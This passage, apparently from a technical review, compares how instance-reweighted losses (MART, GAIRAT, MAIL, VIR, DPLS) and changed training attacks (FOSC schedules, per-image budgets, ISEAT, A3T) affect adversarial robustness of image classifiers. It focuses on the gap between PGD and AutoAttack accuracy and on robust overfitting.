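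A further run should include a case where the weights are certain to matter, such as one perturbation shared by several images. The images would then compete as pixels do in segmentation, so the schedule should change the result. If the schedule helped with a shared perturbation but not with separate ones, that would confirm the explanation. Another way to make the attack treat images differently is to vary a setting whose effect the sign function cannot erase, such as the budget for each image.

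Nobody seems to have run such a comparison. Zou and colleagues' paper doesn't link to any code, and no replication or follow-up of DPGD appears to have come out by December 2026. Other work on robust distillation is easier to check. For example, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) have released the code for *CIARD*, which keeps retraining the teacher on new adversarial examples while the student learns. They report average gains of 3.53% against attacks and 5.87% on clean images across three datasets.

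## Do weights on the training loss reduce overfitting to PGD?

The best-known schemes for weighting the training loss have mostly made overfitting to PGD worse. MART, GAIRAT and MAIL give extra weight to images that are hard for the network to classify. They usually raise accuracy under PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack stays about the same (MART) or drops (GAIRAT and MAIL). Other papers argue that hard images should get less weight instead.

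### How the weights act

Inside a sign-step attack, an image's weight has no effect because each image has its own perturbation and the sign function discards the gradient's length. Neither condition holds in the training update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the adversarial version of image $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate. All images share the parameters, so their gradients can oppose each other, as the pixels' gradients can in SegPGD. The usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, takes steps proportional to the gradient's length. Suppose the loss gradient for one parameter is 2 on image A and −1 on image B. With weights of 1, the sum is 1, so the update lowers the parameter. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the sum is −1.4, so the update raises it.

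For a given network, however, PGD returns the same perturbations whatever the weights are, so the weights do nothing to counter growth in Γ, the difference between the worst loss and the loss the attack reaches. They can even encourage that growth if they are lower for images on which PGD fails to fool the network. A change to the network that makes PGD miss an error on an image then lowers both the loss on that image and its weight.

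### Three ways to pick out hard images

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They point out that adversarial examples are defined only for images that the network classifies correctly when clean, although during training it inevitably gets some clean images wrong. They found that the choice of attack on these images may hardly affect the final robustness, whereas the choice of training loss matters a lot. MART's loss for one image is

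$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + b\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the network's probabilities on the clean and adversarial versions. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds a penalty on the highest wrong-class probability to the ordinary loss. The constant $b$ is usually 5, and the weight on the KL divergence is the factor $1-p_y(x)$. For a clean cat image with a probability of 0.9 on "cat" it is 0.1, and for one with a probability of 0.2 it is 0.8.

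Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed GAIRAT in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). They argue that adversarial training must smooth the network's output around every image, which takes so much capacity that even large networks hardly fit all the adversarial training images within 100 epochs. They conclude that the limited capacity should go to "attackable" images, which lie close to a class boundary, rather than "guarded" images, which lie far from it. They suspect that guarded images, which become more numerous as training progresses, overwhelm the rest and cause robust overfitting.

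In ordinary training, the loss already reflects this distinction because it is large near the boundary and small far from it. They say adversarial training needs explicit weights because of a "blocking effect", in which the model learns to prevent the attack from generating large-loss examples. This effect is close to Γ growing.

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting PGD steps. The attack runs for all $K$ steps, and the count κ goes up by one for each step that begins with the image still correctly classified. The weight is

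$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(s + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

A later comparison by Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, gives the settings as $K=10$ and $s=-1$. For an image that resists three steps, $5(1-0.6)=2$, adding $s$ leaves 1, and $\tanh 1 = 0.762$, so the weight is $1.762/2 = 0.881$. Other counts give these weights:

| Steps resisted (κ) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
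|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000006 |

GAIRAT then divides the weights by their sum over the batch. In a batch of four images with counts of 0, 3, 5 and 10, they get 50%, 44%, 6% and 0.0003% of the total. Equal weighting would give each 25%. An image that resists all ten steps has practically left the training set, at least until the network changes enough for PGD to fool it again. (The weights stay equal for an initial period, because distances mean little in a barely trained network.)

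The count is also only a rough measure of distance. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, PGD can reach the edge of the budget in four steps. A count above four therefore shows how long PGD searched for an error inside the budget rather than how far away the error was.

MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), which *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* introduced in 2021, addresses a related weakness. GAIRAT's count takes only a few values and depends on the path that PGD happens to follow. MAIL uses the probabilities on the finished adversarial example instead. As Fakorede and colleagues give it, the weight is

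$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x'), \qquad w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)$$

The constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin PM grows, and β sets the margin around which it falls. For example, with γ = 10 and β = 0, an adversarial cat image with probabilities of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" has a margin of −0.2 and a weight of 0.88. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the weight to 0.12. With probabilities of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the weight is 0.0002, so MAIL too can give almost no weight to images that resist PGD well.

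### What happens when the attack rescales the logits

A wide network trained with GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 had a reported accuracy of 53.76% under PGD-20, compared with 46.73% for plain adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained such a network with the released code. Their only change to the attack was to multiply the logits by a constant before the softmax when computing the gradient.

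| Training | PGD-20, reported | PGD-20, logits × 10 | Stronger PGD, reported | Stronger PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

(The stronger version of PGD takes 40 steps from each of five random starts.)

They tried constants from 0.01 to 100. Plain training had its lowest accuracy at a constant of 1, which is ordinary PGD, and GAIRAT had its lowest at 10. An attacker can choose the constant, so the fair comparison is between the lowest accuracies, 43.89% for GAIRAT and 46.73% for plain training. By this measure, GAIRAT is almost three points behind rather than seven points ahead.

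Rescaling works because cross-entropy depends on the size of the logits, although the network's decisions do not. Multiplying all logits by $a$ turns the attack's gradient into

$$a\sum_{i\neq y} p_i^{(a)}\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad p_i^{(a)} = \frac{e^{a z_i}}{\sum_k e^{a z_k}}$$

The sign function discards the factor $a$ in front, but scaling the logits also changes the probabilities inside the sum. If a cat image has a logit of 1.0 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0 for each of eight other classes, "dog" has only 22% of the total wrong-class probability at the original scale. The other 78% belongs to classes with much lower logits, and the step follows a mixture of all their gradients. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the share for "dog" to 99.7%, so the attack pushes almost entirely towards the nearest wrong class.

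More PGD steps do not help with this problem. At the suggestion of GAIRAT's developers, Hitaj and colleagues tried PGD with 200 very small steps and found that it hardly lowered the accuracy. This attack maximizes the cross-entropy more precisely, but every step still uses the same mixture of classes.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the weakness to gradient masking and say that a larger constant restores the gradients. This explanation is probably backwards. Croce and Hein restored vanished gradients by dividing the logits of an overconfident network, and multiplying logits makes gradients more likely to vanish. The fact that GAIRAT's logits have to be multiplied suggests that its outputs are too even, as in the example, rather than too confident.

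Part of the drop from 53.76% to 43.89% could be a difference between networks, because the first figure comes from the original GAIRAT paper and the second from a retrained network. Hitaj and colleagues also did not run AutoAttack on the retrained network. They mention that an original GAIRAT network trained with additional, automatically labelled images had 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, so extra data may partly hide or prevent the weakness.

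### PGD and AutoAttack scores

Fakorede and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on all three methods, training each network with four random seeds. The table gives average accuracies, in percent, for an 18-layer network at a budget of 8/255. The gap is PGD-100 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Gap | SVHN, PGD-100 | SVHN, AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
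| Plain PGD | 51.58 | 47.92 | 3.7 | 54.74 | 45.94 | 8.8 |
| MART | 54.03 | 47.61 | 6.4 | 55.54 | 43.39 | 12.2 |
| GAIRAT | 54.91 | 32.89 | 22.0 | 61.37 | 37.27 | 24.1 |
| MAIL | 55.25 | 44.22 | 11.0 | 62.16 | 41.18 | 21.0 |

On CIFAR-10, MART, GAIRAT and MAIL all beat plain adversarial training under PGD and lose to it under AutoAttack. With a wide network, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD by 2.6 points for plain adversarial training, 5.2 for MART, 14.8 for GAIRAT and 11.8 for MAIL. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were 3.8, 4.6, 8.2 and 5.2 points, in the same order. There, GAIRAT and MAIL were behind plain adversarial training even under PGD-100, while MART was half a point ahead of it under AutoAttack.

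Most of GAIRAT's extra gap comes from the loss that PGD maximizes. On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of PGD on a margin loss cut its accuracy to 40.95%, 14 points below its accuracy under 100 steps on cross-entropy. This supports the explanation based on mixed gradients, because a margin loss considers only the nearest wrong class, much as cross-entropy does when the logits are multiplied by 10. GAIRAT also shows a more familiar sign of gradient masking. On the wide network, its accuracy was 52.0% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 57.1% under PGD-100. With plain training, accuracy was almost six points higher under Square Attack than under PGD-100.

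Besides using weights, MART changes the cross-entropy and adds the KL term. Either change could widen the gap, so MART's results do not isolate the effect of its weights. GAIRAT and MAIL isolate that effect better because they change only the weights when applied to plain PGD training.

Liu, Yang and colleagues provide figures from a different research group in their 2025 paper on parameter interpolation. They tested MART and MAIL both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, which helps to separate overfitting to PGD from robust overfitting. These are their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer network:

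| Training | Checkpoint | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | Best | 50.29 | 46.33 | 4.0 |
| Plain PGD | Final | 45.86 | 41.36 | 4.5 |
| MART | Best | 53.70 | 47.45 | 6.3 |
| MART | Final | 48.63 | 43.65 | 5.0 |
| MAIL | Best | 51.15 | 45.16 | 6.0 |
| MAIL | Final | 47.14 | 43.02 | 4.1 |

Under AutoAttack, MAIL is 1.2 points less accurate than plain training at the best checkpoint but 1.7 points more accurate at the end of training. Between its best checkpoint and the end, MAIL loses 2.1 points, MART 3.8 and plain training 5.0. MAIL and MART thus seem to reduce robust overfitting while increasing overfitting to PGD.

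The size of the effect is uncertain. MAIL's gap at the best checkpoint is about half what Fakorede and colleagues measured on the same architecture, perhaps because of different values for γ and β. On SVHN, Liu, Yang and colleagues found the reverse, with gaps of about 11 points for MART and MAIL at the best checkpoint and 16 for plain training. Both methods were also three to four points more accurate than plain training under AutoAttack, but MAIL's robust overfitting was worse. Liu, Yang and colleagues did not include GAIRAT in their comparison, so there is no comparable disagreement about it.

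### Weights that do not forget the easy images

Fakorede and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT and MAIL fail against stronger attacks because they almost remove the influence of less vulnerable images. The weights in the GAIRAT table fit this explanation. Once an image resists ten steps of PGD, training no longer pushes it further from the boundary, and a stronger attack may find the error that PGD missed.

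Their own method, vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR), multiplies two measures of vulnerability and adds a minimum:

$$w = a\,e^{-g\,p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + m$$

The exponential is large when the network has little confidence in the correct class of the clean image, and the KL divergence is large when the attack changes the output a lot. The minimum $m$ keeps every image in training. The table shows how many points VIR adds to each base method.

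| Dataset and network | VIR on plain PGD: PGD accuracy | VIR on plain PGD: AutoAttack | VIR on TRADES: PGD accuracy | VIR on TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | +4.8 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | +5.4 | 0.0 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| SVHN, 18-layer | +6.8 | 0.0 | +3.4 | +4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | +3.5 | 0.0 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 18-layer | +2.7 | +0.4 | +2.9 | +1.9 |

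(PGD takes 20 steps on Tiny ImageNet and 100 elsewhere.)

As Fakorede and colleagues report, VIR applied to plain PGD training clearly improves on GAIRAT and MAIL. Compared with plain PGD training, it gains three to seven points under PGD but essentially nothing under AutoAttack. It avoids the loss of robustness that GAIRAT and MAIL cause, but does not reduce overfitting to PGD. On the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gap between its accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is 8.2 points, more than twice that of plain PGD training.

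An ablation on that network shows that the exponential is responsible. Used alone, it raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.6% to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.9% to 45.5%. The KL factor alone changed neither accuracy by more than half a point. Extra weight on images with low clean confidence therefore reproduces a mild form of GAIRAT's problem.

On TRADES, VIR does raise AutoAttack accuracy, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. The constants Fakorede and colleagues chose make the weights much more even on TRADES than on plain PGD. For example, if two images both have a KL divergence of 0.5, and their clean probabilities on the correct class are 0.3 and 0.9, the first image has 24 times the weight of the second on plain PGD ($a=7$, $g=10$, $m=0.007$), but only 1.7 times on TRADES ($a=8$, $g=3$, $m=1.6$).

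The gain on TRADES may come entirely from a stronger robustness term rather than from weighting images differently. VIR weights only the robustness term, and its minimum weight of 1.6 strengthens that term for every image. For the 18-layer network, ordinary TRADES multiplies the term by 4, while VIR multiplies it by 5 and then by at least 1.6, for a total of 8 or more. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 83.6% to 82.0%, as expected with a stronger robustness term. Running TRADES with a constant multiplier of 8 or more would show how much of the gain comes from weighting images differently.

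The same question applies to the method in *Adaptive Weight Assignment for Adversarial Training Based on Predicted Class Probabilities* (2025) by Atsague, Tian and Fakorede. They argue that one measure of difficulty is not enough, because a network's errors depend on the attack and its perturbation budget. When they raised the budget against a TRADES-trained network from 0.031 to 0.041, PGD-20 fooled it on 76 more deer images, and an attack using the margin loss fooled it on 80 more. Raising the budget again to 0.051 added another 52 and 40 images, respectively. The wrong classes the network chose also changed with the budget.

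Their adaptive weight assignment (AWA) uses a network already trained with TRADES or MART. They attack it with PGD-20 and the margin-loss attack at two larger budgets, 0.051 and 0.061, and record how confident it is in its wrong answers. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\exp(P_{\mathrm{adv}} + P_{\mathrm{nat}})}{c}$$

where $P_{\mathrm{adv}}$ adds up the average confidence in the wrong answers under the attacks and $P_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the average on misclassified clean images. A second network then starts from the first one's parameters and trains with the weight on its KL term.

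On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, adding AWA to TRADES raised accuracy from 53.5% to 55.0% under PGD-100 and from 49.1% to 51.5% under AutoAttack, so the gap between the two attacks shrank from 4.4 to 3.5 points. On the wide network, it shrank from 4.1 to 3.3. When AWA was added to MART instead, the gap grew on both networks. On CIFAR-100, it grew with both TRADES and MART.

These gains are weak evidence about weighting individual images, because AWA's formula, as printed, averages over the batch and gives every image in it the same weight on the KL term. If all the averages were 0.5, the exponent would be 2.5 and, with $c=6$, the weight would be about 2, doubling the term. The second network also benefits from the first one's training, and Atsague and colleagues do not report a control that continues training with a constant multiplier.

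### The case for giving hard images less weight

Other researchers think GAIRAT's weighting goes in the wrong direction. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) ranks training images by difficulty, measured as their average adversarial loss over all epochs. The hardest CIFAR-10 images are more varied than the easiest, and some of them are ambiguous or mislabeled.

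They trained 18-layer networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training, robust test accuracy declined late in training for networks trained on the random images, but not for those trained on the easiest. PGD training on the hardest images overfitted most and failed to produce a robust network, but training on clean images worked reasonably well even with this subset. They also estimated upper bounds on how quickly each network's output can change with its input. After PGD training, the bound was 39 times as high for the hardest subset as for the easiest.

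In a run on the full training set, the network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the loss on the hard images fell fastest while robust test error rose. This timing links hard images to robust overfitting but does not prove that they cause it.

Liu, Huang and colleagues then weighted each image in proportion to the probability the network gives its correct class under attack. An image with probability 0.8 gets 16 times the weight of one with probability 0.05, which is nearly the reverse of MAIL. They applied these weights to a fast training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48%, the published figure for that method, to 46.15%. Replacing the weights with labels softened towards the network's own earlier predictions gave 51.17%. They report no PGD accuracies for these networks, so the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy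 is unknown.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, go further and give some hard images a weight of zero. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and removed 10,000 images partway through training. Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. This second result supports Fakorede and colleagues' explanation, since GAIRAT in effect removes the easy images too.

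Lee and colleagues think that networks can classify the hardest images only by memorizing them. In their test, a network had up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest training images when it had trained on them and 0% when it had not. Part of that gap arises because they picked images that networks often got wrong during training. The selection less easily explains why giving those 5,000 images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set. This result suggests that the network had learned little from the correct labels that made it robust.

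Choosing how many images to remove is difficult, so Lee and colleagues also propose difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which softens labels more for harder images. They measured robustness with PGD and with Adaptive Auto Attack, a faster attack related to AutoAttack. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in percent.

| Training | PGD | Adaptive Auto Attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
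| Plain PGD | 56.44 | 51.80 | 4.6 |
| Hardest tenth removed | 56.18 | 52.56 | 3.6 |
| Same smoothing for all images | 57.20 | 51.99 | 5.2 |
| DPLS | 58.43 | 54.03 | 4.4 |

Removing the hardest tenth lowers accuracy under the weaker attack and raises it under the stronger one, the opposite of GAIRAT's effect. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets, each with plain PGD training and with TRADES. Removal raised accuracy under the stronger attack in all eight cases, though in one by only 0.03 points, and narrowed the gap between the two accuracies in seven. The benefit depends on the perturbation budget, and at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, removal lowered accuracy under both attacks.

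DPLS is more robust overall but does not reliably narrow the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under the stronger attack. On SVHN with plain PGD training, it raised PGD accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% but accuracy under the stronger attack only from 35.2% to 42.0%. The gap nearly doubled, from 17.7 to 34.5 points, and testing with PGD alone would have overstated the gain more than threefold.

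### Probabilistic adversarial training

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also lower an image's weight as its loss rises, but with the different goal of maximizing probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random perturbation of an image does not fool the network. They derive weights proportional to $e^{-\beta\ell}$ and argue that standard adversarial training emphasizes extreme cases too much. They also replace PGD with an attack that adds random noise at every step.

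An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way had a probabilistic robustness of 80.6% at the largest noise scale and an accuracy of 32.5% under PGD, compared with 77.0% and 45.8% after PGD training. Training with the new attack but without the weights gave 79.8% and 32.2%, so the change of attack accounts for the loss of PGD accuracy and most of the gain in probabilistic robustness.

The weights are probably too similar to have much effect. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir give β = 0.001 as an example value, chosen to keep the weights of hard images from collapsing. With that value, an image with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. When they added the weights to ordinary PGD training, PGD accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.9 points across four settings, and probabilistic robustness at the largest scale changed by between −1.1 and +3.2 points. Differences between training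 runs could explain these changes better than weights that differ by half a percent.

### Which overfitting the two sides measured

The disagreement over hard images is mainly about what causes robust overfitting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the growing number of guarded images, while Liu, Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues attribute it to fitting the hardest images. Lee and colleagues' training curves support the second explanation. After the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy hardly changed on the easiest training images but rose sharply on the hardest, while test accuracy fell. However, giving hard images extra weight does not always worsen this decline. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' tests, MAIL reduced it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

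The tests by Hitaj and colleagues and by Fakorede and colleagues concern overfitting to PGD. The logit-scaling attack shows that GAIRAT's robustness was overstated, but it does not show that fitting hard images causes the late decline in test accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite the attack as refuting GAIRAT's claims and supporting their own. Lee and colleagues' removal experiments are more informative because they include a weaker and a stronger attack. They are the best evidence that reweighting training images can reduce overfitting to PGD, and the change that worked was dropping the hardest images.

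"Hard" also covers different kinds of image. GAIRAT's count is zero both for a clean image just past the boundary and for a mislabelled one far beyond it, so both get the full weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that the distant images may be outliers worth discarding, but leave them in. MAIL and MART likewise give the most weight to the images with the worst predictions. It could be right to give more weight to borderline images and less to those far beyond the boundary, and combining MART with DPLS comes closest to that. MART gives more weight to misclassified images, while DPLS softens the labels of the hardest ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the combination raised accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack from 52.2% to 53.2%, with a slightly smaller gap.

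## Does changing the attack during training work better than weighting?

Changing the attack during training has raised AutoAttack accuracy by about two points in tests where weighting the training loss lowered it. But accuracy under PGD usually rises by more than accuracy under AutoAttack, so changing the attack has mostly not reduced overfitting to PGD. Researchers have varied the attack's strength over the course of training and from image to image, and they have also varied the kind of attack.

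### Weak attacks first

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, found that strong PGD examples early in training can leave the final network less robust. They needed a measure of how well an attack has maximized the loss, and defined the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a perturbation δ and the loss gradient $g$ at the perturbed image,

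$$c(\delta) = \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \langle \delta'-\delta,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle = \sum_j |g_j|\,\big(\varepsilon - \delta_j\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\big)$$

Each input value contributes to FOSC the size of its gradient times the distance it could still move in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of eight levels, a value with a gradient of 0.5 contributes 0 if the attack has shifted it by +8, 1 if by +6, and 8 if by −8. A lower FOSC means a better-converged attack, and zero means that, to a first approximation, no small allowed change would raise the loss.

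If the loss were concave within the budget, FOSC would be an upper bound on Γ, the attack's shortfall from the worst loss. Wang, Ma and colleagues assume strong concavity in their convergence proof, but a strongly concave loss has only one peak, and Mądry and colleagues found many. On a real network, FOSC can therefore be zero at a low peak even when a higher one exists. It is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so an attack on a network with masked gradients could fail even with a FOSC of zero.

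In their main experiment, Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 120 epochs. PGD reached a much lower FOSC at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the network trained on the best-converged examples when it had learned least. They suspected that it overfitted to these examples, and replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust, and PGD converged better late in training, when over 35% of examples had a FOSC below 0.1, compared with under 30% in the original run.

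They then built a gradual schedule. At epoch $t$, PGD stops changing an image once its FOSC falls to

$$c_t = \max\big(c_{\max}(1 - t/T'),\; 0\big)$$

or after ten steps. With their CIFAR-10 settings of $c_{\max}=0.5$ and $T'=100$, the threshold is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on, when nearly every image gets all ten steps. The table compares this schedule with standard training and with an older method that simply increases the number of PGD steps over time. Figures are accuracies in percent.

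| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD on a margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 66.31 | 44.39 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Growing number of steps | 72.40 | 45.54 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| FOSC schedule | 72.17 | 48.06 | 42.40 | 37.26 |

The schedule beats standard training by 3.7 points under PGD-10, the training attack, but by only 0.9 under the margin loss. The gap between the two tests is 8.1 points with standard training and 10.8 with the schedule, so by this measure the schedule increases overfitting to PGD. On a wide network, the schedule beat Mądry and colleagues' published figures by 2.9 points under PGD-20 and 0.5 under the margin loss.

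The margin loss was the closest they came to testing an attack absent from training. On perturbations computed on other networks, the schedule's accuracy was about six points higher, but so was its clean accuracy, and transferred PGD-20 perturbations lowered either network's accuracy by less than one point. *A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.70% for the wide network, which is probably a copying error because it exactly matches the network's published PGD-20 accuracy.

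### A different budget for each image

The sign function cancels DPGD's weights, but it cannot cancel a change in the budget. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, give each training image its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha m_i}, \qquad m_i = p_y(x_i) - \max_{k\neq y} p_k(x_i)$$

The margin $m_i$ is the one MAIL uses, but computed on the clean image. With α = 0.58, the value they use for CIFAR-10, an image with a margin of 0.9 gets a budget of 13.5 levels, an image on the class boundary gets the usual eight, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 gets six. They argue that the usual budget hardly raises the loss of an image far from the boundary, so training learns little from it.

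A second version replaces the margin with a measure of how far the class probabilities are from the probability of the correct class. An odd side effect is that, with ten classes, an image that the network confidently assigns to a wrong class gets about 9.7 levels, more than an image on which the network is completely undecided.

Large budgets can stall training early on, so the first 80 of 110 epochs use a uniform budget of 4/255. These results, in percent, are for a wide CIFAR-10 network tested at 8/255. SPSA is an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. MMA is an older method that gives each image the shortest perturbation that fools the network.

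| Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 56.12 | 51.92 | 4.2 | 61.05 |
| Budget by margin | 59.18 | 54.16 | 5.0 | 63.07 |
| Budget by spread | 59.36 | 54.08 | 5.3 | 63.14 |
| MMA | 57.12 | 44.52 | 12.6 | 59.87 |
| MAIL (loss weights) | 60.49 | 47.11 | 13.4 | 59.25 |
| GAIRAT (loss weights) | 60.76 | 42.29 | 18.5 | 52.32 |

The two new budget rules provide the best evidence that changing the attack can work better than weighting the loss. MAIL and GAIRAT have the highest PGD accuracy, but the budget rules beat them by seven to twelve points under AutoAttack. The budget rules also beat standard training against attacks not used in training. Setting budgets by margin adds 1.0 point under Square Attack, 2.0 under SPSA, and 2.6 under a version of AutoAttack that limits the total length of the perturbation.

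The gap between PGD and AutoAttack still widened slightly. It widened more on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network (from 4.8 to 6.3 points) and on SVHN (from 9.7 to 12.1), and narrowed only on Tiny ImageNet (from 6.1 to 5.3). MMA lost more than seven points under AutoAttack, so individual budgets don't guarantee robustness.

Some of the gain may come from a larger average budget rather than from adjusting the budget to each image. Most training images have a positive margin, so the average budget is above 8/255 in the last 30 epochs. The right control would give every image the same enlarged budget after the same warm-up.

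Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, think it is a mistake to give robust images larger budgets. They measured how far they could move each CIFAR-10 training image in the direction found by PGD-50 before an adversarially trained 18-layer network changed its prediction. The prediction changed within the budget for about 20% of the images, but stayed the same at twice the budget for about half. For about 14%, it stayed the same at any distance, even when a person could no longer recognize the image. In their view, training has already made these images too robust at the expense of the vulnerable ones.

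ISEAT weights part of its training loss toward the vulnerable images. It penalizes differences between the logits on the clean image and those on the adversarial image after a small, damaging change to the network's weights. This penalty is multiplied by 1 for the image in the batch whose loss the attack raises most, and the multiplier falls in equal steps to 1/128 for the image whose loss the attack raises least. Every image also keeps its full cross-entropy loss, so ISEAT, unlike GAIRAT, never removes the easy images from training.

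These opposite policies lead to nearly the same robustness. Perturbing the network's weights during training improves robustness by itself, giving a wide CIFAR-10 network about 54% accuracy under AutoAttack in both papers. Adding per-image budgets based on margin raises this to 56.0%, and ISEAT reaches 56.5%. Weighting the training loss can therefore work as well as per-image budgets when the weights apply to a well-chosen penalty, but the results don't show which images need more attention. Li and Spratling compare ISEAT with other methods only on AutoAttack accuracy, which doesn't show whether ISEAT widens the gap.

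### Should the attack push images that are already wrong?

Altinisik and colleagues argue that attacking images the network already misclassifies makes adversarial training more prone to overfitting. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, PGD moves the image further into the "dog" region. Training then has to bend the class boundary around a point deep on the wrong side. A large network can do this, but the resulting boundary may fit new images badly.

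Their method, A3T, replaces the correct label $y$ in the attack with the label $\hat y$ that the network predicts for the clean image:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta'),\, \hat y\big), \qquad \text{then minimize } \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \text{ over } \theta$$

A3T uses ordinary PGD training for correctly classified images and reverses the attack for misclassified ones. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes along the line $x_1+x_2=1$, and the point (0.3, 0.3) belongs above the line. With a budget of 0.1, PGD moves the point to (0.2, 0.2), whereas A3T moves it to (0.4, 0.4), closer to the correct side.

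SegPGD and DPGD instead keep raising the loss of misclassified items. In segmentation, this helps keep fooled pixels misclassified. This isn't needed in classification, where DPGD moves a misclassified image about as far in the wrong direction as PGD does. A3T avoids this, but it often lowers the loss of these images, so it no longer aims for the inner maximum on them.

Altinisik and colleagues use "overfitting" mainly to mean the loss of accuracy on clean test images, and A3T does reduce that loss. A wide network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 89.0% clean accuracy with A3T, compared with 87.3% with standard PGD training and 84.2% with MART using ordinary cross-entropy. At the best checkpoint, accuracy against the PGD-20 attack was 54.6% for A3T, 52.7% for standard training and 56.3% for MART.

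The effect on robustness to other attacks is less favourable. In Altinisik and colleagues' table, A3T has 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.0% for standard training. But the 44.0% matches the AutoAttack result for Mądry and colleagues' original network, and Li and Spratling got 53.4% from standard PGD training on the same architecture, with 85.9% clean accuracy. Compared with that baseline, A3T is about one point less robust and three points more accurate on clean images. Its PGD-20 accuracy still fell by 2.2 points late in training, and Altinisik and colleagues conclude that misclassified images are not the main cause of robust overfitting.

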